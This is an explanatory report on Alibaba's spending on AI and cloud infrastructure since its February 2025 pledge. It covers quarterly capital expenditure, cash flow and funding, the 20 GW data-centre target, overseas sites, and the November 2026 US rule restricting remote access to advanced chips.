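# Alibaba's spending on AI infrastructure since 2025

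## The February 2025 pledge of RMB 380 billion

On 24 February 2025 the Chinese technology company Alibaba Group announced that it would invest at least RMB 380 billion (about $53 billion) in cloud computing and AI infrastructure over the next three years. According to Alibaba Group's *Alibaba to Invest RMB380 billion in AI and Cloud Infrastructure* (2025), a short article on the company's website, this is more than it spent on AI and cloud in the previous decade. The company's Hong Kong exchange filing of the same day omits that comparison and consists mostly of legal cautions. Alibaba made the announcement voluntarily, as a statement of intent with no contract or penalty attached. It warned that results could differ materially from the plan and accepted no duty to update the announcement beyond what the law requires.

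Alibaba, which Jack Ma and others founded in Hangzhou in 1999, makes most of its money from the shopping sites Taobao and Tmall. Its cloud business, Alibaba Cloud, rents out computing power, storage and software from its data centres over the internet. Qwen is the group's family of AI models, many of which outside developers can download and adapt. Its chip company, T-Head, designs AI chips and other processors.

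### What the words cover

"Infrastructure" suggests capital expenditure, meaning money spent on lasting assets such as servers, chips and buildings rather than on wages or electricity. The Chinese wording is narrower than the English. Li (2025), in *豪掷3800亿砸向云与AI 阿里在下怎样一盘大棋*, describes the pledge as "more than" RMB 380 billion for cloud and AI *hardware* infrastructure, which seems to exclude software and research staff.

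Alibaba pledged to spend "at least" RMB 380 billion and set no upper limit. Its managers later said they would probably exceed that sum, as The Stack reported in *Alibaba will "overshoot" on AI spending plans despite losses*.

Alibaba pledged to spend the money "over the next three years" without giving a start date. *Alibaba bets big on AI* (Trivium China, 2025) takes this to mean the calendar years 2025 to 2027. Three years from the announcement would end in February 2028, and three of Alibaba's fiscal years, which end on 31 March, would run from April 2025 to March 2028. Shifting the period by one quarter adds or removes about RMB 30 billion at either end, so the choice of dates could determine whether Alibaba meets the pledge if its spending is close to RMB 380 billion.

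Alibaba did not publish a yearly schedule, but its chief executive, Eddie Wu, had outlined one four days earlier on the December-quarter earnings call. According to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Alibaba Group Q3 2025 Earnings Report* (2025), Wu expected annual capital expenditure to be "more or less equal" across the three years, with swings between quarters depending on when suppliers deliver and when data centres are ready.

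Alibaba did not say how it would divide the RMB 380 billion between China and other countries, although by Li's account it already ran data centres in 29 regions and had announced new ones in Thailand, Mexico, Malaysia, the Philippines and South Korea. It also did not separate spending on AI from spending on ordinary cloud services such as databases and web hosting. Gary Yu, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked on the call how much would go on chips, and how much of that on American ones. Wu declined to answer, saying that it would mean itemising the equipment in Alibaba's data centres. Alibaba also did not say how much data-centre capacity the pledge would fund in gigawatts (GW, a billion watts each), although operators often state capacity as the power their sites can draw.

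Yu asked about American chips because US export controls require a licence to supply advanced chips to certain countries and companies. At the time of the call, these rules covered the chips themselves but generally not remote access, meaning the use of chips in another country's data centre over a network. Wu replied that Alibaba had built its cloud to run on many kinds of chip, so that policy changes "will not affect us". His answer addresses compatibility but does not show that Alibaba could buy enough chips of any kind.

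The pledge is only part of what Alibaba planned to spend on AI. The RMB 380 billion covers only infrastructure, according to Chen's report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, *Alibaba Sinks After CEO Says Chinese Firm Will Invest USD52 Billion*. On 20 February Alibaba Group (2025) had said it would also invest in foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as Qwen, and applications built around them, and in the use of AI in its existing businesses, such as Taobao. It gave no sum for either area. The plan for existing businesses includes "computing power", so a server that runs an AI feature on Taobao could count either as infrastructure or as part of that plan.

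The servers are used for training, which builds a model from data, and inference, which runs the finished model for users. Training a frontier model, one at or near the best general capability of its time, requires many advanced chips at once, while the load from inference grows with the number of users. Wu told analysts that 60% to 70% of new customer demand since the Chinese New Year was for inference. A good part of the planned capacity was therefore for renting to customers, regardless of what Qwen might need.

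### More than the past decade?

Trivium puts the past decade's total at roughly RMB 376 billion but does not explain what it counted. A rough reconstruction from two sources gives about the same total. Figures from the data aggregator TickerLeague put Alibaba's capital expenditure for fiscal 2016 to 2024 at about $47 billion, or RMB 315 billion at 6.7 to the dollar, near the average rate of those years. Alibaba Group's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2024 Results* (2025) reports another RMB 60.3 billion in purchases of property and equipment between April and December 2024.

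The conversion is so approximate that the fit may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that Trivium counted the capital expenditure of the entire group over just under ten years. Caixin Global, in *Alibaba's $53 Billion Bet on an AI and Cloud Expansion Windfall* (2025), likewise compared the pledge with "total capital expenditure". Alibaba owned supermarkets, department stores and a logistics company in that period. Even in the March quarter of 2024, when it was already building up its cloud, Alibaba Group attributed only "the majority" of capital expenditure to cloud infrastructure. Past investment in cloud and AI alone must therefore have been well below RMB 376 billion, and on that reading Alibaba's claim holds.

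Alibaba's claim that the pledge exceeds its cloud and AI spending over the previous decade would be false if "spending" included running costs. The cloud division had revenue of RMB 87.9 billion and an adjusted operating profit of RMB 8.1 billion in the nine months to December 2024, which implies costs of about RMB 80 billion. At that rate, the division would spend RMB 380 billion in under four years, so Alibaba must have meant investment in assets.

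The comparison is also less striking than it sounds, because a fast-growing company spends much less at the start of a decade than at the end. TickerLeague's figure for fiscal 2016 is only $1.7 billion, while the last nine months of the decade accounted for about a sixth of the total.

### The pledge of April 2020

Alibaba had made a similar pledge in April 2020, when its cloud division said it would invest RMB 200 billion, then worth $28 billion, over three years. Accounts differ on what the money would cover. Huang (2020), in *Alibaba will invest $28 billion in the cloud*, said it would go to infrastructure such as data centres. Tang (2020), in *AliCloud to Invest USD28.3 Billion on Tech, Data Centers*, called it additional spending and included research on core technologies. China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud announces mammoth infrastructure investment* (2020) put research and development first.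 A company release in July, carried by ANSA (2020), described the plan as covering Alibaba Cloud's "infrastructure and product portfolio".

It is unclear whether Alibaba kept its earlier pledge. According to TickerLeague's figures, the whole group's capital expenditure totalled $19.7 billion in fiscal 2021 to 2023, which match the three years of the pledge almost exactly. That is about $8 billion less than Alibaba pledged, but the pledged investment could have included research salaries, which are not capital expenditure. Alibaba reports product development costs only for the group as a whole, so outsiders cannot work out the cloud's share. It also stated no baseline for measuring "additional" investment. If Alibaba did invest the full amount, at least $8 billion of it went on something other than capital expenditure.

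The 2025 pledge is easier to track because it is about hardware. But the capital expenditure Alibaba reports each quarter still covers the whole group, including whatever it buys for its other businesses.

### Why then

Zhao (2025), in *重要时间节点,阿里宣布投入3800亿元建设云和AI硬件基础设施*, discussed the announcement alongside two events. One was the worldwide success of DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up whose models had cost far less to train than many rivals'. The other was a symposium for private business in Beijing on 17 February, where President Xi Jinping praised the private sector. Jack Ma attended, having kept a low profile since 2020, when regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group and began a long crackdown on technology companies. Many observers saw the meeting as a show of support for the industry, according to Fortune's *Alibaba pledges over $50 billion in new AI and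 cloud investment* (2025).

Alibaba's equipment purchases had already more than quadrupled year on year in the last quarter of 2024, so neither event can have started the build-up. The events may have affected the size of the plan or the decision to publish a number.

DeepSeek's success suggested that good models need fewer chips, in which case the world may need fewer data centres. Trivium took the opposite view, arguing that cheaper inference raises the return for companies that host the models. Wu made a similar argument on the call. He said that models from different vendors were growing more alike, and that all of them, open or closed, would need a cloud to run on. He compared AI to electricity and Alibaba's cloud to the power grid.

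Wu's larger reason was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he called the company's "first and foremost goal" and described as AI that can replace or achieve 80% of human capabilities. He argued that because wages make up about half of the world's economic output, AGI could influence or even replace that half. This argument concerns how large the gains from AGI could be, but does little to show when it might arrive or how much of the proceeds would go to the owner of the data centres.

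### The shares and the doubters

Investors liked the results and the talk of AI on 20 February. The New York shares rose by as much as 11% that day, Fortune (2025) reported, and the Hong Kong shares gained more than 14% the next day. After the pledge, the shares fell by up to 3% in Hong Kong on Monday 24 February and closed 10.2% down in New York.

The fall is better explained by a memorandum that President Donald Trump issued the Friday before than by the pledge, which Yicai's headline linked to it. In the memorandum, Trump told officials to restrict Chinese investment in the United States and explore new limits on American investment in strategic Chinese technology (Fortune, 2025). He also called for a review of the legal structure through which Alibaba and many other Chinese companies list their shares in America (Investing.com, *Alibaba, US-listed Chinese stocks rebound after sharp Monday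 sell-off*, 2025). Wittenstein (2025), in *Alibaba shares tumble as Trump order stirs China trade angst*, blamed the memorandum, and the pattern of losses supports this explanation. Other Chinese companies' shares also fell, and the losses were larger in New York than in Hong Kong or mainland China (BNN Bloomberg, 2025), as one would expect if the threat was to American listings. Alibaba's shares were up more than 4% in early New York trading on Tuesday.

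The pledge was also not very surprising. In a Bloomberg report that Advisor Perspectives republished, Citigroup analyst Alicia Yap said it beat her estimate by about RMB 30 billion, or less than 10%.

That report also noted reasons for doubt. Analysts at TD Cowen had just found Microsoft cancelling leases on data centres, possibly a sign that it was building more than it would need. Robert Lea and Jasmine Lyu of Bloomberg Intelligence called Alibaba's plan a "speculative, risky gamble", because AGI would take a significant breakthrough and any payback was uncertain. Their criticism applies more to Wu's argument about AGI than to his more modest one, since customers who rent servers for inference pay whether or not AGI arrives, though they may not pay enough. Alibaba's plan was also small by American standards, at roughly $18 billion a year. Microsoft expected to spend $80 billion on AI data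 centres in a single fiscal year, and Meta some $65 billion in 2025.

### RMB 31.7 billion a quarter

RMB 380 billion spread evenly over twelve quarters is about RMB 31.7 billion a quarter. Alibaba's capital expenditure in the last quarter before the pledge, October to December 2024, was RMB 31.8 billion. The table shows a slightly narrower measure from the same results, purchases of property and equipment excluding office campuses, because it can be compared with earlier periods.

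| Period | Average per quarter, RMB billion |
|---|---|
| April–December 2023 | 5.8 |
| April–September 2024 | 14.5 |
| October–December 2024 | 31.4 |
| The 2025 pledge over twelve quarters | 31.7 |

The pledge commits Alibaba to investing at more than double its mid-2024 rate, which means keeping up the latest quarter's pace for three years. Group spending would have to be somewhat higher than that, because not all of it goes to cloud and AI.

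The spending has strained Alibaba's free cash flow, which fell 31% from a year earlier to RMB 39.0 billion in the December quarter. Alibaba defines free cash flow as cash from operations less purchases of equipment and intangible assets, excluding spending on office campuses and certain deposits that merchants pay to protect buyers. Operations brought in RMB 70.9 billion that quarter, from which Alibaba deducted RMB 31.4 billion for equipment and RMB 0.5 billion for the change in deposits.

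The cloud division could not have funded the programme alone. Its revenue that quarter was RMB 31.7 billion, the same as the pledge's quarterly average, and its adjusted operating profit was RMB 3.1 billion. Taobao and Tmall earned RMB 61.1 billion on the same measure. Wu also warned that depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment over its years of use, would reduce the cloud division's margins, though he expected customers to take up the new capacity quickly. If they were slow to do so, Alibaba could draw on its cash, which at the end of 2024 was RMB 378.5 billion net of debt, almost as much as the pledge.

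## The raised targets and the money spent

Alibaba has not publicly replaced its RMB 380 billion spending target with a larger sum. Between September 2025 and May 2026 its managers said repeatedly that they would spend more, and in September 2026 they set a goal in gigawatts rather than in money.

### From RMB 380 billion to 20 gigawatts

In September 2025 Wu said that Alibaba would spend more than RMB 380 billion, but he didn't name a new total. This commitment added little to the 2025 pledge, which was already to spend "at least" that amount. He also forecast that the company's data centres would use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, which is growth of about 26% a year.

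Managers went a little further on the November 2025 earnings call, forecasting that the RMB 380 billion might be "on the low side", according to MarketBeat (2025). They cited supply constraints, which suggests that Alibaba would have bought more equipment if more had been available, and said the revenue from the spending was hard to quantify.

In January 2026 the Chinese business publication LatePost reported that Alibaba was considering spending RMB 480 billion, 26% more than the pledge. Alibaba does not appear to have confirmed this figure. Neither its *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026), published two months after LatePost's report, nor its *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) sets a new total. After the November 2026 results, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (Rao, 2026) still described the plan as "more than" RMB 380 billion.

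In May 2026 managers forecast that Alibaba would "overshoot" the pledge, again without saying by how much. In September the company set a target of building more than 20 GW of data centres with partners by 2032. This was the first of these statements to include a size and a date, though Wu said two months later that Alibaba might lower the target.

The new target may be less of an increase than it looks. If Alibaba's data centres drew about 2 GW in 2022, the tenfold increase forecast a year earlier would bring them to 20 GW, and the new target would be the same forecast in another unit. Growth of 26% a year from 2 GW would give 5 GW in 2026, close to estimates of 5 or 6 GW for Alibaba's present capacity. The match is only suggestive, because energy use also depends on how heavily the servers are used.

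### Spending by quarter

The table compares capital expenditure with the cash that Alibaba's operations brought in and with free cash flow, in RMB billion.

| Quarter ending | Capital expenditure | Cash from operations | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | about 24 | 27.5 | 3.7 |
| June 2025 | 38.7 | 20.7 | −18.8 |
| September 2025 | 31.5 | 10.1 | −21.8 |
| December 2025 | 29.0 | 36.0 | 11.3 |
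| March 2026 | about 27 | 9.4 | −17.3 |
| June 2026 | 67.7 | 22.9 | −44.7 |
| September 2026 | 50.5 | 15.7 | −34.5 |

Most of the figures come from Alibaba's results announcements, including its *Announcement of the September Quarter 2025 Results*. The figures for the September 2026 quarter come from two Eastmoney news reports on the results, *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) and *阿里最新财报* (2026).

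Capital expenditure for the two March quarters is estimated by subtracting free cash flow from cash from operations, both of which Alibaba reported in May 2026. In four of the other five quarters, this method comes within RMB 1 billion of the reported capital expenditure. For December 2025 it is RMB 4.3 billion too low, so the estimates could be off by a few billion.

Alibaba's managers talked about spending more well before the company did so. From July 2025 to March 2026, it spent an average of about RMB 29 billion a quarter, less than the RMB 31.7 billion that the pledge implies. The company was not yet keeping up with the pledge when managers called it too low in November 2025, which fits their complaint about supply.

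Spending in the June quarter of 2026 was more than double that of a year earlier. Alibaba attributed the rise partly to fluctuations in procurement cycles, with large orders falling in some quarters and not others. It said it had also bought more central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run ordinary software, because it expected customers to use more AI agents. An agent carries out a task in many steps, and between calls to the AI model it may search files, open web pages or run code, all of which runs on CPUs. Alibaba also said that a broad range of chip components had become more expensive.

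Alibaba repeated these reasons for the September quarter, but now listed the faster expansion of its computing capacity first and procurement cycles last, according to Eastmoney. Spending was 60% higher than a year earlier but 25% lower than in the June quarter, so timing probably inflated the June figure. The average of the two quarters, RMB 59 billion, is a better guide to the pace of spending in mid-2026 than either figure alone.

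Higher component prices also make the pledge easier to meet, because Alibaba set it as an amount of money. If the price of a server rises, buying it adds more to the total but provides no more computing power. Alibaba has not said how much of the rise in spending came from higher prices, so its capacity may have grown much less than its spending.

### Progress towards the pledge

From April 2025 to September 2026, Alibaba's capital expenditure was about RMB 244 billion, which is 64% of the pledge in half the time. At the September quarter's rate, Alibaba would spend the remaining RMB 136 billion by early June 2027. Alibaba never gave a start date for the pledge, so the count could also begin on a different date.

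| Assumed start | Spent by September 2026, RMB billion | Share of pledge | Share of three years gone | Pledge reached at RMB 50.5 billion a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | 268 | 70% | 58% | April 2027 |
| 24 February 2025 | about 253 | 67% | 53% | May 2027 |
| 1 April 2025 | 244 | 64% | 50% | June 2027 |

The choice of start date moves the finish by less than two months, and Alibaba is ahead of an even schedule on all three.

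These totals cover the whole group, not only cloud and AI. The finance chief, Toby Xu, said that Alibaba had put about RMB 120 billion of capital expenditure into AI and cloud infrastructure in the four quarters to September 2025 (Alibaba). The group's total for those quarters was about RMB 126 billion, so roughly 95% went to AI and cloud. If the share has stayed the same, the total since April 2025 falls to about RMB 232 billion, or 61% of the pledge, and the projected completion date moves to July 2027. Alibaba would be behind schedule only if the share were below 78%, which is unlikely because the company attributes the rise in spending to AI.

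Alibaba will therefore almost certainly meet the pledge unless it cuts its spending sharply. Even at RMB 31.7 billion a quarter, it would meet the pledge in the last months of 2027.

LatePost's unconfirmed figure of RMB 480 billion over three years works out to RMB 40 billion a quarter. Alibaba has averaged RMB 40.7 billion a quarter since April 2025. If it kept to the September 2026 rate until March 2028, it would spend about RMB 547 billion in all. LatePost's figure therefore now looks low, whether or not Alibaba ever adopted it.

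### Where the money comes from

Operations brought in about RMB 115 billion in cash in those six quarters, less than half of what Alibaba spent on equipment and buildings. The shopping business, the main source of that cash, was weak for part of the period as Alibaba spent heavily on quick commerce, the delivery of meals and groceries soon after the customer orders them. The adjusted operating profit of its Chinese shopping division fell from RMB 44.3 billion in the September quarter of 2024 to RMB 10.5 billion a year later.

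This makes free cash flow a poor measure of the AI programme in the year to March 2026. Free cash flow swung by RMB 120 billion, from an inflow of RMB 73.9 billion to an outflow of RMB 46.6 billion. Alibaba reported that cash from operations fell by RMB 87 billion in the same year, which accounts for nearly three quarters of the swing. The clearest case is the December quarter of 2025, when free cash flow fell by 71% although capital expenditure was lower than a year before. Alibaba blamed quick commerce for the fall.

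Since April 2026 the cause has instead been capital expenditure, which rose by RMB 48 billion from a year earlier in the six months to September. The outflow almost doubled to RMB 79 billion, even though operations brought in RMB 38.6 billion, somewhat more than a year earlier.

Shopping profits have recovered. In the June quarter of 2026, the reorganised e-commerce group, which now includes the international shopping sites, made an adjusted operating profit of RMB 39.7 billion. The combined cloud and chip division made RMB 5.6 billion, and the division that develops Qwen and its apps lost RMB 13.9 billion. In the September quarter, e-commerce profit was more than three times that of a year earlier, mainly because quick commerce lost much less, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%*. Shopping profits still do not cover current capital expenditure.

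Alibaba has made up the difference partly from its reserves. Its cash and other liquid investments, before subtracting debt, fell from RMB 597 billion in March 2025 to RMB 474.5 billion in June 2026. Some of the money went to shareholders rather than data centres. In the nine months to December 2025, Alibaba spent RMB 41 billion on dividends and share buybacks, more than its RMB 29 billion shortfall in free cash flow.

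Alibaba has also borrowed, though the sums are small compared with its reserves. In the September quarter of 2025 it raised RMB 21 billion, net of related hedging costs, from convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for Alibaba shares. It raised another RMB 11 billion from exchangeable bonds, which lenders can normally exchange for shares in another company. It also took out RMB 14.5 billion in bank loans that quarter, repaid RMB 12 billion in the next, and borrowed RMB 11 billion more in the June quarter of 2026.

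In August 2026 Alibaba sold HK$80 billion (about RMB 70 billion) of new shares. According to Rao, it said all of the money would go into AI, mostly infrastructure. The sale covers a little more than three months of capital expenditure at the mid-2026 rate, but it diluted existing shareholders. Alibaba had RMB 474.5 billion in liquid funds at the end of June, so it did not need the money for immediate bills. It was more likely preparing for several years of cash outflows.

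### Payback within three years

Wu has defended the outflows by saying that AI computing requires capital expenditure before growth can follow. Rao reported that Wu called the return fairly certain and expected Alibaba to recover the cost within three years. Managers were much less definite in November 2025.

To recover RMB 244 billion in three years, Alibaba needs to make about RMB 20 billion a quarter. Profit before depreciation is the right measure because the company has already paid for the equipment. In the September quarter of 2026, the cloud and chip division made RMB 8.8 billion after depreciation. The whole group's depreciation was roughly RMB 11.8 billion in the June quarter, judging by the gap between two profit measures Alibaba reports. Adding all of it to the division's profit gives a rough estimate of RMB 20.6 billion, which is just enough.

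This calculation favors Wu because it counts depreciation on Alibaba's warehouses, and profits from older servers and ordinary cloud services, as returns on the new equipment. But the servers that Alibaba bought in mid-2026 cannot have earned much by September, and the division's revenue rose 53% from a year earlier to RMB 61 billion. AI products brought in RMB 17.9 billion of that, twice as much as two quarters before. Payback in three years is possible if that growth continues, but current profits do not show that it will happen.

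Another difficulty is that some of the cloud division's customers are other parts of Alibaba. The Qwen division lost RMB 10.5 billion in the September quarter, three times as much as a year earlier, and Alibaba attributed this partly to the cost of inference for the Qwen app. When the Qwen division buys computing from the cloud division, the cloud division's profit on the sale is matched by a cost elsewhere in the group. Servers can therefore earn back their cost in the cloud division's accounts well before they do so for Alibaba's shareholders.

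Wu kept to a target of more than $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030, with a profit margin of 20%. The division's current revenue, including sales within the group, is about $36 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow by around 30% a year to meet the target. Wu expected growth of 30% to 45% in the next year, and growth at the lower end would be barely enough.

### Positive cash flow in late 2028

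On the November 2026 call, Wu said investment would peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028. He expected cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028, as more of T-Head's chips became available. Xu was less specific, promising to invest prudently in line with market conditions and to make free cash flow positive "as early as possible", the Hong Kong Economic Journal reported.

Alibaba can probably afford to wait. After the share sale, the July dividend and the September quarter's outflow, it should have had about RMB 490 billion in cash and liquid investments. Seven more quarters of outflows at the September rate would use about RMB 240 billion by mid-2028, leaving roughly half before further dividends or debt repayments. But if 2027 is the peak, the outflows could be considerably larger, and a one- or two-year delay in the turnaround would matter much more than it would have in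 2025.

Investors had reason to be uneasy about the results. Net profit tripled to RMB 64.5 billion, but only because Alibaba booked RMB 73.3 billion in interest and investment gains, largely from rises in the value of its shareholdings. Without such items, profit was RMB 19.9 billion, well short of the RMB 26.6 billion the market had expected. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares had lost more than 5% that day before the results came out. In early New York trading they rose 4% and then turned down, according to headlines on now Finance, the Hong Kong site that carried the Journal's report. The wider Hong Kong market was also falling, and Wu's warning about the US rule came at the same time, so the share moves don't show how much the spending itself worried investors.

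### Is 20 gigawatts within reach?

Goldman Sachs reportedly expects Alibaba to add 1 to 2 GW a year. Alibaba would need to add about 2.4 GW a year to go from 5 or 6 GW at the end of 2026 to 20 GW at the end of 2032. At Goldman's pace, it would have 11 to 18 GW by then, 2 to 9 GW short of 20 GW.

Partners could supply the rest, since Alibaba said it would build the 20 GW with them. An estimate of what Alibaba adds by itself would leave out their sites. Alibaba also already rents data-centre space, and it reported higher co-location fees in the December quarter of 2025 because its cloud business grew. Under co-location, a company puts its own servers in someone else's data centre. The servers count as capital expenditure, but the rent is a running cost, so Alibaba can add gigawatts without paying for the buildings up front. Whether this explains the gap depends on how much of the 20 GW will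 come from partners and landlords, and on whether Goldman counted that capacity.

Timing may also explain the gap. The 2.4 GW is an average over six years, and Alibaba is unlikely to add the same amount each year. Its capacity would also go from 5.5 GW to 20 GW if it grew by a steady 24% a year, adding about 1.3 GW in 2027, 2 GW in 2029 and nearly 4 GW in 2032. Goldman's range fits the first three years of this path well, so the forecast and the target conflict only if Goldman meant its range to hold until 2032.

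Alibaba's capital expenditure in the September quarter of 2026 is equivalent to about RMB 200 billion a year. If that buys 1 to 2 GW, adding 4 GW a year in the later years would cost Alibaba RMB 400 billion to 800 billion annually at the same prices, unless partners paid for much of it. Even the low end of that range is more than Alibaba pledged in February 2025 to spend over three years.

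## Data centres abroad and the US rule of November 2026

The 20 GW target covers Alibaba's data centres worldwide, and the company has been adding sites in Asia, Europe and Latin America. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts remote access to American AI chips in other countries and has put the target in doubt.

### The sites

Alibaba Cloud groups its data centres into regions, such as Paris or Johor. A region has one or more availability zones, each with its own power and network so that a fault in one does not stop the others.

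The company announces most of its plans at its Apsara conference each September. In 2025 it promised its first data centres in Brazil, France and the Netherlands, and more in Mexico, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia and Dubai, all within about a year (Alibaba Cloud, 2025). In 2026 it promised its first regions in Türkiye, Finland and the Netherlands within 12 months, and expansion in five other places (Alibaba Cloud, 2026). The table shows the status of these plans in early December 2026.

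| Place | Plan or opening | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Johor, Malaysia | Region with two data centres, 9 June 2026; a third by 22 November | Open |
| Paris, France | Region with two zones, 17 June 2026 | Open; expansion planned |
| Japan and Mexico | New data centres, mid-2026 | Announced as new |
| South Korea | Third data centre, August 2026 | Open |
| Netherlands | Region with two data centres, October 2026 | Open |
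| Brazil | First data centre, promised September 2025 | Not in the 2026 plan |
| Türkiye and Finland | First regions, promised September 2026 | Planned by September 2027 |
| Germany, United Arab Emirates and Hong Kong | Expansion, promised September 2026 | Planned by September 2027 |

A mid-2026 release from Alibaba Cloud mentions the Japanese and Mexican sites, and TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud adds a third data center in South Korea* (2026) covers the Korean one. The third Johor site is Alibaba's sixth data centre in Malaysia, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews, which reported the opening three days after the US rule took effect.

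Alibaba Cloud (2026) described the Johor region as part of the $53 billion (RMB 380 billion) investment it announced in 2025, so that pledge includes building abroad. It is unclear what each site cost or whether Alibaba owns or rents each building. Alibaba Cloud's worldwide count of availability zones rose from 91 to 107 between the two conferences, but zones vary so much in size that the count is a poor measure of computing power.

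On 17 November, the day after the US government released its rule, Caixin reported that Alibaba Cloud would focus its construction over the next year on Hong Kong. The September plan had listed Hong Kong last of the five places due for expansion.

### What the sites are for

Alibaba's stated reasons for building abroad are commercial. Alibaba Cloud (2026) said it opened the Paris region for European customers in retail, software, sport and other fields who want cloud services located in Europe. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Alibaba Cloud's European push continues with first public cloud region* that the company also cited data residency for the Dutch region, meaning that customers' data stays in a particular country or area. Servers closer to customers also respond faster.

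Chinese cloud companies first went abroad mainly to serve Chinese businesses there. They now compete for local customers too, the analyst Chen Jing told the state-run Global Times (Ma, 2026, *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand*). Chen also cited a need to secure computing and power.

A data centre abroad does not by itself give Alibaba access to the best American chips. According to guidance from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs the export controls, exporters already needed a licence to supply such chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. Nvidia therefore needed a licence to ship them to an Alibaba data centre in Johor, just as it did for one in Hangzhou.

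A Chinese company could instead rent chips that a Malaysian or Singaporean company had bought and installed in its own data centre, using them over a network. The bureau had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that exception. It also includes "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier arrangements, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert by the law firm Morrison Foerster, so operators who relied on the old opinions may still face some legal risk.

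### Who trains models abroad?

*Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reported that some Chinese companies have rented computing power abroad to train AI models. The best evidence comes from Tencent, one of Alibaba's main rivals. Its president, Martin Lau, said that everyone would have less advanced computing power, regardless of when they had started "leasing or building capacities outside of China". He also said that training the next version of Tencent's Hunyuan model would take longer, which suggests that Tencent does some of its training abroad.

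Wu was less direct about Alibaba, saying it was "too early at this stage" to know how the restrictions would affect Qwen (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). His remark suggests that Alibaba might lose something it uses or had planned to use for Qwen, but it does not show that the company has trained Qwen on rented chips abroad.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents Chinese companies computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which the bureau's old opinions appeared to allow. US officials also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China itself, which would be illegal without a licence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

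The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If the estimate refers to chips physically in the country, it is evidence of smuggling rather than remote access. It does not link Alibaba to either.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access through data centres abroad could supply roughly a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chan reports the estimate without the method, so its reliability is hard to judge. The share depends on how many chips China will make, import and smuggle, and how many its companies will rent, and smuggled chips are especially hard to count. The estimate also predates the rule, so it is best read as a forecast of what China might have had without the rule. If so, ending remote access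 completely would cut China's expected computing power by roughly a third, unless Chinese companies found other chips.

Renting was already getting harder. Nine days before the government released its rule, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that Nvidia had reportedly told its cloud customers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China.

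### The rule step by step

The bureau released the rule on 16 November as an interim final rule, a kind of US regulation that takes effect before the public has commented on it. It came into force when it was published on 19 November. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, wrongly reported that it took effect on release, three days earlier. The public can comment until 19 January 2027 and the bureau may then revise the text, but companies have to comply in the meantime.

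The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires suppliers to get a licence to export advanced AI chips, re-export them or transfer them within a country if they know the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give certain companies a "significant" volume of computing power. The rule covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba therefore counts as Chinese under the rule.

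The licence requirement covers advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, and related software and technology. It applies even to foreign-made servers that contain advanced American AI chips, however small the chips' share of the server's value. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

The threshold for "significant" computing power is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, which draw roughly one megawatt, or a twenty-thousandth of Alibaba's 20 GW target. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the limit allows for small customers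 but not for frontier training.

Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading chips across them. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from unconnected operators. That could work for inference, where each site can answer users separately, but large training runs need the chips to exchange data constantly.

The bureau will review applications case by case, so the rule is not an outright ban. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. Alibaba could use this exemption for Taobao but not for Qwen.

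Data centres that already provide Chinese companies with more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Operators that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", which would most hurt those that need more American chips. An operator that starts such a service later, with chips it already owns, also needs a licence.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers meet reporting requirements. Stan (2026) describes these as monthly reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Chips sold directly to Alibaba already required a licence, so this part of the rule mainly affects the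 local companies that might rent chips to Alibaba.

The rule also tightens checks on factories that make advanced chips for designers in restricted countries. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that the government never enforced.

Hong Kong is part of China under US export controls, as Morrison Foerster notes, so a company based there counts as Chinese and exporters need a licence to send advanced chips there. If Alibaba does concentrate its building in Hong Kong, it will have to use mainly Chinese chips or less powerful foreign ones at the new sites, unless the US grants licences. The city may still suit customers who want servers close to mainland China.

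### Closing a loophole or "economic coercion"?

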